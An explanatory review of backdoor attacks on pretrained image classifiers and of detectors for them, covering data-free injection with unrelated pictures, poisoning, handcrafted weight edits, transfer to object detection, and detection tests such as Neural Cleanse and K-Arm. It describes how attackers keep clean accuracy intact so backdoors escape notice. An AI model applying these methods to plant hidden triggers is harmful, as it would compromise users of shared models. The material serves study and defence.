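# Backdoors planted in large pretrained classifiers with other data, and how well they are detected

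## Backdoors, pretrained classifiers and what a detector decides

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". Training a good one takes a lot of data and computing time, so many people download a *pretrained classifier*, which somebody else has trained, and either use it as is or train it a little further on their own pictures. Very often it was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

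Suppose a developer releases an ImageNet classifier on a public model-sharing site. A third party downloads it, spends about an hour changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and uploads the altered copy. A user tests the copy on ordinary photographs, gets roughly the accuracy the original developer advertised, and starts using it. Anyone who knows to paste a certain small pattern into a picture can then make the classifier output "goldfish", whatever else the picture shows.

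Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) describe this chain of developer, attacker and user in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, and they carried out the attacker's part on an ImageNet model released by Hugging Face. The altered model classified 80.22% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80.56% before. When the researchers added their pattern to the pictures, the model assigned 100% of them to the class the researchers had chosen. They planted the backdoor in about 72 minutes on a single graphics card, using photographs of faces, which are unrelated to the ImageNet task.

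The hidden behaviour is a *backdoor* (some researchers say "Trojan"), the pattern that activates it is the *trigger*, and the class that the attacker chose is the *target class*. The attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a classifier for US street signs that labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if the sign had a particular sticker on it. The paper explains the idea by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies the picture and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final step that lets the second overrule the first. A real attacker usually can't add a second network, because the user expects a certain architecture, so both jobs have to fit into the same set of weights. The backdoor is hard to spot in large part because it only changes the values of those weights slightly and adds no component that a defender could find.

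Two figures measure the attacker's success. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. *Attack success rate* is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. This rate is above zero even before the attack. Before Lv and colleagues altered their ImageNet model, it already assigned 0.11% of the pictures with the trigger to the target class, and for a ten-class model the figure was 10.31%. Both figures are close to what we would expect if the trigger had no effect and every class got an equal share.

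Checking accuracy on clean data does not protect the user from a backdoor, since an ordinary test set contains no triggers. The small loss of accuracy does not reveal the backdoor either. In *TRIGS*, Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2023) further trained a public ImageNet model with 81% accuracy to make 1,200 versions, half of them with a backdoor. Accuracy fell to around 79% in the clean versions and to between 78% and 79% in the backdoored ones, too close to tell the two groups apart.

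### The patch trigger

The simplest trigger is a small patch that covers part of the picture. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, write it as

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where x is the original picture, p is the pattern, and x' is the picture with the trigger in it. The mask m has the same dimensions as the picture, with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication works pixel by pixel.

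*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) uses pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, with a 4 × 4 pattern of eight white and eight black pixels in the bottom-right corner. The mask holds 16 ones and 1,008 zeros, so the patch covers 1.6% of the picture. On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel near the middle with brightness 0.6 has m = 0, so the formula gives 1 · 0.6 + 0 · p = 0.6 and leaves it unchanged. A corner pixel with brightness 0.3, under a white part of the pattern, has m = 1, so the formula gives 0 · 0.3 + 1 · 1 = 1, which replaces the original brightness with the pattern's.

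Lv and colleagues use a slightly more general version with a blend ratio α, so that a pixel under the mask becomes (1 − α) · x + α · p. With α = 0.2, the same corner pixel becomes 0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.44, a faint tint instead of a solid patch.

Many triggers do not fit the formula. An attacker can add a barely visible disturbance across the whole picture, use a second network to compute a different trigger for each picture, or make the trigger work only on pictures from one source class. Lv and colleagues assume the simplest case, in which one fixed trigger makes the classifier label a picture of any class as the target class.

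### Backbone, head and what "large" means

A classifier has two parts. The *backbone* turns a picture into a list of numbers called *features*, and the *head* turns the features into one raw score per class, called a *logit*. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer. In most current architectures the head is small, often a single linear layer. Yu and colleagues write the logit of class i in that case as

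zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the feature list, wᵢ is a list of weights belonging to class i, and bᵢ is a constant. For a backdoor with target class t to work, a picture carrying the trigger must produce features for which z_t is larger than every other logit. In a 1,000-class model it has 999 rivals to beat. The attacker can get there by changing the backbone, so that the trigger produces unusual features, or the head, so that the target class responds more strongly, or both. (The words are not quite standard. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, call the front part of the network its "head" and the back part its "tail".)

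The split matters to anyone who trains a downloaded model further, because they usually replace the old head with a new one that has the right number of classes. This doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

Much of the research on detecting backdoors uses small models, a common example being a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The original ResNet-18 was designed for much larger images, so researchers commonly shrink the filters in its first layer and remove an early pooling step, as in *First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine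 Learning Models* (2025). The CIFAR-10 version in *ResNet* (2025) has about 11 million parameters.

The model at the other end is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of the kind introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts a picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and treats them much as a language model treats words. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 squares. The model turns each square into a list of 768 numbers, adds one extra list to collect information about the whole picture, and passes them all through 12 layers. After the last layer, the extra list becomes the feature list that goes to the head. PyTorch's *vit_b_16*, a standard downloadable version, has 86,567,656 parameters and classifies 81.07% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

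| | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Picture size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Training pictures | 50,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Parameters | about 11 million | about 87 million |
| Features entering the head | 512 | 768 |
| Parameters in a linear head | 5,130 | 769,000 |
| Ordered pairs of source and target class | 90 | 999,000 |

The last row matters most for a detector that examines every pair of classes in turn. The second model has about eight times as many parameters as the first, but about eleven thousand times as many pairs. Size and class count can also vary independently. PyTorch's *resnet18*, for example, is a small network, with 11.7 million parameters, but it has all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A detector could in principle cope with many parameters and fail on many classes, or the reverse.

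### Who holds what

The attacker in the opening case has the model's architecture and can read and change all of its weights, but has no data from the model's task. Lv and colleagues argue that this is realistic for models whose developers withheld the training data because it consisted of medical records, financial transactions or identity data. It is a little artificial for ImageNet, whose training pictures are public, so ImageNet is best read as a stand-in for a large task whose data are private. Many detection studies assume a stronger attacker. Zhang and colleagues assume one who controls the whole training process, and Hussein and colleagues planted their backdoors by putting triggers on 1% of real ImageNet training pictures.

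The defender has the finished model and does not know the trigger, the target class or whether there is a backdoor at all. If the defender also had a trusted copy of the original file, a comparison would show that somebody had changed it, but not what the change does, and plenty of honest people retrain models and upload the results. So detectors generally start from the suspect model alone, plus whatever else their designers think a defender could have:

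- Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, allow the defender a separate set of clean, labelled pictures from the same task. Their reasoning is that a user probably has some, if only to measure the model's accuracy.
- Hussein and colleagues allow the defender a collection of other models, some clean and some backdoored, on which to train the detector. The defender can get these from a trusted source or make them from a small set of clean data. Models that a defender makes for this purpose are *shadow models*.
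- Zhang and colleagues allow no pictures from the task, clean or otherwise. Yu and colleagues also do without pictures, and their method doesn't need to read the head's weights either, since it only feeds numbers into the head and looks at the logits. Methods that need no clean samples from the task are *data-free detectors*.

Inspecting a finished model for backdoors is one of several defences. Someone who controls the training can search the training data for pictures with triggers in them, and someone who runs a deployed model can screen each incoming picture. The user who downloaded the ImageNet classifier has no training data to search. That user can still screen incoming pictures, but only once the model is in use, and screening doesn't establish whether the model should be used at all. Here, *detector* means a method that inspects the finished model and decides whether it contains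 a backdoor.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for a model and flag the model if the score passes a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of backdoored models the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean models it flags. For example, a detector might give four backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean models the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four backdoored models and one of the four clean ones, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but misses a second backdoored model. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all the backdoored models but also flags half of the clean ones.

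*AUC* (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored models with scores 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four clean models, the one with 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one with 0.3 scores higher than two. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

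A detector can have a good AUC and still make mediocre decisions. Hussein and colleagues ran an existing detector, MM-BD, on 200 small ten-class models from a public collection, half of them backdoored. Its AUC was 0.90, but only 79% of its yes-or-no answers were right. Its scores ranked the models in roughly the right order, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

In some studies, a detector must do more than decide whether a model has a backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which tests models with 10 to 43 classes, counts a detection as a success only if the method also identifies the correct target class.

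If a detector misses a backdoor, the user deploys the attacker's model. If it raises a false alarm, the user throws away a good model or damages it by trying to remove a backdoor that isn't there. The rarer backdoors are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Yu and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11% for their detector, HTell, on a benchmark of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models that spans 14 architectures. Even at those rates, a detector run on a site with 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, would flag about 10 backdoored models and about 211 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in 22 would be real.

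The user with one downloaded classifier also needs some idea of what clean models score, because a single score means little without it. Researchers disagree about where that knowledge can come from. One view, represented by HTell, is that planting a backdoor distorts a model regularly enough for a fixed test to find the trace. Hussein and colleagues think that hand-made rules fail too easily and that a detector has to learn the trace from examples of clean and backdoored models. A third view is that detection cannot currently be relied on for pretrained classifiers. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) is the main support for this view, a study of more than 30,000 models in which existing data-free detectors failed on most of the pretrained ones.

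## How a backdoor is planted in a large classifier with unrelated data

The first backdoor attacks relied on the real training data. Gu and colleagues used *poisoning*. They added a trigger to some of the training pictures, gave those pictures the label they wanted, and trained the network on them together with the ordinary ones. Their network classified US traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. When the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean pictures averaged 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

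In the test of retraining on Swedish signs, the hypothetical user had only clean pictures, left the convolutional layers unchanged, and retrained the last few layers from scratch.

| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored and strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

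The trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract seems to refer to the strengthened network, in which the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger. With the trigger present, that network scored 25.1 points below the honest one. It was also 4.4 points worse on clean signs, which a careful user might notice.

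The backdoor survived because those neurons were in layers that the retraining did not change. But the Swedish network had five new classes, and the trigger was not linked to any particular one, so the attacker could only use it to make wrong answers more common.

### Working without the training data

An attacker who downloads a finished model often has no training pictures to poison. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) first tried to get around this by further training VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people, on photographs of other people with a trigger added. The trigger then worked on 99% of the new photographs, but on only 36% of photographs from VGG-Face's own dataset. The researchers' explanation is that this kind of further training changes the weights only slightly, to preserve what the network can already do, and that these changes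 were too small to override its strong existing response to faces it had been trained on.

The researchers generated training pictures from the model itself. They started from an average face and adjusted its pixels until the network identified it as a particular person with high confidence, and they repeated this for every person on the list. Most of the resulting pictures look nothing like the person, but they work as training data. The researchers computed the trigger in a similar way. They searched for pixel values that strongly excited a neuron inside the network, since an arbitrary logo might not do so, and then retrained the later layers to connect that neuron to the target class.

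This worked much better. The altered network recognised 75.4% of the original clean pictures, 2.6 percentage points fewer than before, and the attack succeeded on 95.5% of the original pictures. But the method has to synthesise stand-in data for every class, which took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days) on a laptop for VGG-Face.

In *DBIA*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) again used ordinary pictures from another task. They estimated that the 2018 method would need about 23 hours on an ImageNet transformer and theirs less than three minutes. Their method exploits *attention*, the calculation that determines how much each part of a picture contributes to a transformer's result. They searched for a trigger that attracts as much attention as possible, so that the rest of the picture has little influence. They then adjusted a small share of the weights to connect the trigger to the target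 class.

They tried this on three ImageNet transformers, with CIFAR-10 pictures as the substitute data. The attack success rate was 98.20% for Swin Transformer, 97.38% for DeiT and 79.25% for ViT, and clean accuracy fell by between 1.15 and 2.15 points. ViT's success rate was 99.98% on CIFAR-10 pictures carrying the trigger, and an attacker with no ImageNet pictures would have seen only this higher figure. The drop was larger in Liu and colleagues' first attempt, where a backdoor that looked nearly perfect on the substitute pictures did much worse on the real ones.

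The method also failed on convolutional networks. When the attack's success rate on a ResNet-50 reached 33.65%, clean accuracy had dropped from 73.90% to 61.55%. A VGG19 lost 18 points of accuracy at about the same success rate. The researchers attribute this to the lack of attention in convolutional networks, which leaves no equally good way to tell which part of a picture the network is using.

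### Keeping the altered model close to the original

Two years later, much the same group published an attack that handles both kinds of network. Lv and colleagues start from the original model, make a copy, and train the copy on substitute pictures to reduce one quantity:

L = L₀ + λ · L₁

L₁ is large when the copy fails to assign substitute pictures carrying the trigger to the target class, so reducing it plants the backdoor. L₀ measures how far the copy's logits on substitute pictures without the trigger have moved from the original model's. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

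Suppose the substitute pictures are faces and the target class is "hen". An ImageNet model has no general class for faces, but it still produces 1,000 logits for one, which might include 4.1 for "wig", 2.0 for "sunglasses" and −1.3 for "hen" (these numbers are invented). L₀ trains the copy to produce the same logits for that face. These logits replace the correct label used in ordinary training, so it doesn't matter that "wig" may be wrong. When the face carries the trigger, L₁ trains the copy to rank "hen" above every other class. The attacker therefore needs no labels or pictures of hens.

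Lv and colleagues argue that a backdoor learned on faces also works on pictures of fish because the background carries no useful information during this part of the training. The pictures with the trigger have nothing in common except the trigger, yet they all have the same label. The background is then close to random noise, and training strengthens the connection between the trigger and the target class. One set of varied pictures works about as well as another for this purpose.

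By the same reasoning, if training rewards the model for ignoring everything except the trigger, the model will get worse at using everything else, and its ordinary accuracy will suffer. L₀ is meant to prevent this, but it may not, since keeping the logits fixed on faces doesn't guarantee that they stay fixed on fish. Lv and colleagues say they "believe" that matching the logits on the substitute pictures will keep the two models close, and they offer measurements rather than a proof.

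One of these compares the two models' logits by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. For the ImageNet ViT, it was 0.9891 on the substitute pictures and 0.9857 on real ImageNet pictures. For VGG16, an older convolutional network with about 138 million parameters, the figures were 0.9994 and 0.9976. The attacker can calculate only the first figure in each pair, but for these models it was close to the second. The two figures were a little further apart for a small CIFAR-10 model, at 0.9999 and 0.9746.

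The researchers tested this more directly by removing L₀. They applied ordinary poisoning, as in Gu and colleagues' attack, to the same two ImageNet models, using photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Clean accuracy fell to 0.1% for both models, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every picture when there are 1,000 equally common classes. The attack success rates were 99.95% and 100%, but a classifier that answers "hen" to every picture would also have an attack success rate of 100%.

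The balance between the two parts, set by λ, also affects clean accuracy. With a fixed λ, a CIFAR-10 model lost 13.70 points and a face-recognition model lost 14.03. When the researchers adjusted λ during training based on each part's performance, the CIFAR-10 model lost about one point.

### How well it worked

The table gives Lv and colleagues' main results for image classifiers. CIFAR-100 is a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and the researchers removed any pictures it shares with CIFAR-10.

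| Model and task | Classes | Substitute pictures | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 1,000 | Celebrity faces | 80.56% | 80.22% | 100% | 72 minutes |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1,000 | Celebrity faces | 70.52% | 70.16% | 99.31% | 53 minutes |
| VGG16, face recognition | 2,622 | Other faces | 79.08% | 77.22% | 100% | 46 minutes |
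| Small convolutional network, German traffic signs | 43 | CIFAR-100 | 98.08% | 96.10% | 94.46% | 11 minutes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.38% | 89.37% | 99.71% | 6 minutes |

The two 1,000-class models lost the least accuracy, which is a little surprising. The attack doesn't seem to get harder with more classes, although five models with different architectures and substitute pictures are too few to establish a trend. The face-recognition row is weaker evidence about unrelated data because its real and substitute pictures both show faces.

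The two ImageNet accuracies after the attack may be wrong, because the paper's tables give different figures for them. The main results table lists 80.22% and 70.16% for CelebA faces. A later table comparing substitute datasets gives those same figures for collages of four CelebA faces, and 79.74% and 69.87% for single faces. A third table, on reducing the size of the substitute dataset, gives 78.59% for the ViT with single faces. The first two tables both list the VGG16 success rate of 99.31% under single faces, so the main table may have combined two rows by mistake. Depending on which figure is right, the ViT lost between 0.34 and 1.97 points. The loss is small in every case, and all the substitute images consisted of faces.

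The comparison of substitute datasets also includes an attacker who uses real ImageNet pictures. In that case, the ViT kept 80.54% accuracy and VGG16 kept 70.47%, with attack success rates of 99.95% and 100%. When the attacker had only single faces, accuracy was 0.8 points lower on the ViT and 0.6 points lower on VGG16. This strongly supports the claim that the background hardly matters, at least when the trigger is large, as it was in these tests, where it covered a sixteenth of the picture.

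Real data help when the trigger is small. On the CIFAR-10 model, a plain coloured square covering 1.56% of the picture succeeded 51.97% of the time when the backdoor was planted with substitute pictures, compared with 95.27% for ordinary poisoning with real ones. When the square covered 6.25% of the picture, the two rates were nearly equal (99.71% and 99.89%). An attacker can make up most of the difference for small triggers by computing a trigger that suits the model, as Liu and colleagues did in 2018. This raised the small trigger's success rate to 90.77%. Planting several backdoors in one CIFAR-10 model was harder still, and with three of them the average success rate was only 56.40%.

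The times in the table depend on a shortcut. Many of the CelebA pictures are redundant for this purpose, and the researchers kept only about 2% of them, choosing pictures that differ from one another both in appearance and in the logits that the original model gives them. With the full set, planting the ViT's backdoor took 71.85 hours on the same graphics card. The shortcut also worked on RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network for ImageNet, where it cut the time from 74.23 hours to 1.06. That model lost 0.29 points of clean accuracy, and the attack success rate was 100%. (Lv and colleagues also ran detectors on their backdoored models, but only on ones with 10 or 100 classes.)

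### Attacks that skip the retraining

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without retraining the classifier. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original weights and, as Lv and colleagues describe it, attaches a small separate network that recognises the trigger. Gu and colleagues had used a similar pair of side-by-side networks, but only to explain the idea. On Inception V3, another ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded 99.85% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.47 points. But it changes the architecture, so a defender can find the extra network by looking for it.

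Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, keep the architecture and edit the weights directly. A trained network contains many neurons that have little effect on its answers to ordinary inputs. The attacker finds some that react to the trigger, then strengthens both that reaction and their connection to the target class. In principle this requires no training data, but the researchers used a small number of pictures similar to the training data to see which neurons they could change without hurting accuracy.

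On four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and a face-recognition task), Hong and colleagues' edited models had backdoor success rates of at least 96% and lost less than 3% accuracy. These results don't show how well the method would work on a 1,000-class ImageNet model. The method still matters for detection because Hong and colleagues could choose their edits partly to evade particular detectors, and a detector that looks for the side effects of poisoning may find none in a model that was edited rather than poisoned.

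### Carrying over to other tasks

People also use ImageNet classifiers to build systems for other tasks. An *object detection* system draws a box around each object in a picture and names it, and an *instance segmentation* system marks the pixels that belong to each object. Developers often build both kinds of system by adding new parts to a classifier's backbone.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, tested whether a backdoor in a classifier carries over to an object detector built on it. (This is a different Liu from the 2018 attack.) They planted backdoors in ResNet-50 classifiers during training on ImageNet, then kept the backbone fixed and trained the detector on top of it with clean pictures. Their attacker has real ImageNet data, so the experiment is evidence about what a backdoor can do once it is in a backbone, not about whether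 somebody could plant it with unrelated pictures.

Older kinds of backdoor mostly disappeared in the object detection system, where an attack succeeds if the system draws a box around the trigger and labels it as the target class. Gu and colleagues' method succeeded up to 99.99% of the time in the classifier, but no more than 0.03% of the time in the object detection system. The best of the seven older methods reached 9.37% there, and Liu and colleagues' attack reached 88.20%. When Liu and colleagues trained the new parts on COCO, a different image dataset, their attack reached 86.64% to 99.00% for object detection and 88.90% to 99.60% for instance segmentation, depending on the target class.

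The researchers made two changes to achieve this. First, they gave the trigger the texture of the target class, so a trigger for "banana" has the colours and surface of bananas. Backbones use such textures for many tasks, so the parts added for a new task are likely to use them too. Second, they showed the trigger on a blank white background in the poisoned training pictures, instead of in an ordinary scene. When they put the same trigger on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the attack's success rate in object detection fell from 88.20% to 20.35%.

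This result is compatible with Lv and colleagues' claim that the background hardly matters, because their claim is about classifiers and this result is about object detection. A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so the backdoor works whether the classifier has learned to respond to the trigger alone or to the trigger within a scene. An object detector has to judge the small region that contains the trigger, where a learned response that partly depends on the rest of the scene is not much use. A backdoor planted by Lv and colleagues' method, with a trigger pasted on faces, might well fail to carry over to object detection, though neither paper tests this.

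For larger models, Liu and colleagues roughly followed what a supply-chain attacker would do, taking finished versions of ViTAEv2, a family of vision transformers, and training them a little further on a small set of ImageNet pictures that included poisoned ones. In object detection systems built on these models, the attack success rate was 52.90% for the version with 0.1 billion parameters and 55.60% for the one with 0.6 billion. The attack was more visible than in the smaller networks. The 0.1-billion-parameter version's classification accuracy dropped from 84.71% to 80.76%, and its object detection score from 54.60 to 50.10 out of 100.

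The table also lists a 100% success rate in classification for the untouched 0.1-billion-parameter model. Unless that is a misprint, the model already classified the banana-textured trigger as a banana before the attack, so the classification figures can't show whether the backdoor works. The object detection figures are better evidence because their success rate was 0.70% before the attack.

A user who only replaces the head has much less protection from the backdoor than one who retrains most of the network. The experiments with ResNet-50 kept the backbone fixed. When Liu and colleagues let the later parts of the backbone change as well, the backdoor's success rate in object detection fell below 20% after six passes through the clean training data. Gu and colleagues' results with Swedish signs fit the same pattern, because the retraining didn't change the layers that recognised the trigger.

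### Known cases

Researchers made every backdoored model described here, and none of these papers reports a backdoored image classifier found on a public model hub. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because the papers are about building attacks, and the victim of a well-made backdoor sees nothing unusual until someone uses the trigger.

Gu and colleagues came closest to a field study when they examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which they describe as the most popular source of pretrained models in 2017. The Zoo was a wiki page listing 39 models, and an attacker could have edited it to point to a different file. Users could protect themselves by comparing a file's *hash*, a short code computed from its contents, with the one on the model's page, but 22 of the pages that the Zoo linked to had no hash. For Network in Network, a well-known model, the published hash did not match the file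 that users downloaded, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash, and they found no sign that an attacker had exploited these weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues came closer to a real attack in 2018. They took two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, from a model-sharing site and made backdoored versions that scored 2.7 and 0.3 points higher than the originals on the public ImageNet data. They got the higher scores by including that data in the retraining, so the gains may not have carried over to new pictures. Still, a user comparing models by their published accuracy would have had reason to prefer the backdoored ones. The researchers did not upload them, for security and ethical reasons.

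An attacker would also have to get people to download the altered copy. Liu and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that this is harder if users go to the original developer's site and verify the weights. Gu and colleagues recommend digital signatures for the same reason. Neither measure helps if the developer is the attacker, or if the user wants a version adapted by a third party. In either case, users have to inspect the model itself. None of these papers estimates how common backdoored models are, so users can't tell what share of alarms is likely to be false.

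## The view that every backdoor leaves a trace a fixed test can find

An attacker can choose from many triggers, but a working backdoor always has much the same effect: a small change to the input makes the model put pictures of many different classes into one class. In a clean model, no class should be that easy to reach. A defender could therefore measure how easy each class is to reach, without knowing what the trigger looks like. If one class is far easier to reach than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor and that class is the target. The defender compares classes within the same model, so they don't need a second model that is known to be clean.

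*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best argument that an attacker can hardly avoid leaving such a trace. Images in an ordinary class vary. A "bird" class, for example, contains many species, seen from different distances and in different light. A trigger looks nearly the same every time, and the attacker needs this consistency so that the model learns the trigger quickly and gives it priority over everything else in the picture. But training on many copies of one pattern also causes overfitting. The model's response to the pattern grows much stronger than the attack needs, which raises the target class's logit and lowers all the others.

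They illustrate this with a linear model, in which the logit of class c is w_c · x. Suppose that after training, the correct class beats every other class by at least τ on every training picture. For a clean picture x of class s, this means

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

The attacker adds a trigger v to the same picture and labels it as the target class t, so the model must also satisfy

(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

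Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

With τ = 5, the trigger has to cancel a lead of at least 5 for class s and then build a lead of at least 5 for class t, so it contributes at least 10 by itself. An ordinary picture only needs a lead of 5. Both numbers are minimums, but the derivation doesn't rule out a strange input that gives some clean class a lead of 12.

Wang and colleagues also trained small networks to sort points in a plane into three classes, with 500 training points per class. Adding 10 backdoor points gave an attack success rate of 92%, and adding 100 gave 99%. The target class had an abnormally large maximum lead in both networks, and this was more obvious in the one with 100 backdoor points. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear networks, and in an approximation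 of two-layer ones, a backdoor makes the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, and that this effect grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned examples multiplied by the size of the trigger. Both results suggest that an attacker can't make a backdoor more reliable without leaving a larger trace.

The same reasoning should apply to a backdoor planted with unrelated pictures that share only the trigger. But to turn this reasoning into a test, the defender needs a standard for what an ordinary class or model looks like, and that standard is usually the part that might not hold for a large model.

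### The smallest trigger for each class

Bolun Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) introduced the best-known test in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It relies on *trigger reconstruction*, which means searching by optimisation for a pattern that pushes many inputs into one class. The defender takes some clean pictures, supposes that class t is the target, and looks for a patch that minimises

(loss for class t) + α · (size of the patch)

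The loss is large when the model fails to assign pictures with the patch to class t. The size is the sum of all the values in the mask, which can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1 so that the patch can shrink gradually. The number α sets the balance between the loss and the size. Without the size term, the search could cover each picture with a photograph of a goldfish, and that photograph would count as a trigger for "goldfish".

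The defender repeats this for every class and compares the sizes. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller patch than the others, because the attacker's trigger, or something close to it, already does the job. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual a size x is with an *anomaly index*:

|x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is the middle patch size across all classes. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the middle value of the classes' distances from that median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

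The table gives three invented ten-class models, with the patch sizes in ascending order.

| Model | Patch sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 22, 76, 80, 84, 86, 88, 91, 95, 99, 102 | 87 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Clean, with one easy class | 60, 80, 84, 86, 88, 90, 91, 95, 99, 102 | 89 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Backdoored, with uneven classes | 22, 35, 50, 64, 80, 95, 110, 130, 150, 170 | 87.5 | 40 | 1.1 |

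In the first model, the distances from the median are 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15 and 65, so the MAD is 7.5. The smallest patch is 65 below the median, so its index is 65 / (1.4826 × 7.5) = 5.8. The next smallest has an index of 1.0, so Neural Cleanse correctly flags only one class.

The index gets the other two models wrong. In the clean model, a patch of size 60 is not especially small, but it counts as an outlier because the other classes have such similar patch sizes. In the third model, the backdoor's patch is as small as in the first, but it doesn't stand out because the clean classes' patch sizes vary so much. The index works only if the clean classes all have similar patch sizes, with no outliers, which is less likely in a model with 1,000 classes because any of them could be an outlier.

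A small patch can fool some clean models too. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, point out that adding a dog's nose to pictures of cats may be enough to make a model label them as dogs. They also found, in a clean traffic-sign model, a small pattern that changed the predicted class from one sign to another and resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. If a pattern like this sends most inputs to one class, it is a *natural trigger*, and patch size alone can't distinguish it from a backdoor. ImageNet has more than 100 classes of dog, so many of its classes could differ by small features like these.

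Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the search's computation to a practical amount. A backdoor might work on pictures of every class or only on pictures of one source class, so a thorough defender has to run one search for each class and one for each ordered pair of classes. For N classes, that is N + N(N − 1) = N² searches, or a million for an ImageNet model.

K-Arm divides its time among these searches as a gambler might divide money among slot machines (the "arms"). It runs every search for two rounds, then continues one search at a time. It picks the search with the best record 70% of the time, judged by how quickly the patch has been shrinking and how small it is now, and picks at random the other 30%. It includes random picks because the true target can start badly. In one backdoored model, the target class's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round, so a method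 that kept only the early leaders would have dropped it.

Even two rounds for each of a million searches would be too many, so K-Arm first discards unpromising classes. When looking for a backdoor that works on every class, K-Arm keeps a class only if that class's logit is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean pictures. This cut the candidates in an ImageNet model from 1,000 to 20. The reasoning is that a poisoned picture of a cat still shows a cat, so training links cats, and everything else in the poisoned pictures, to the target class. This makes the target's logit slightly high even without the trigger.

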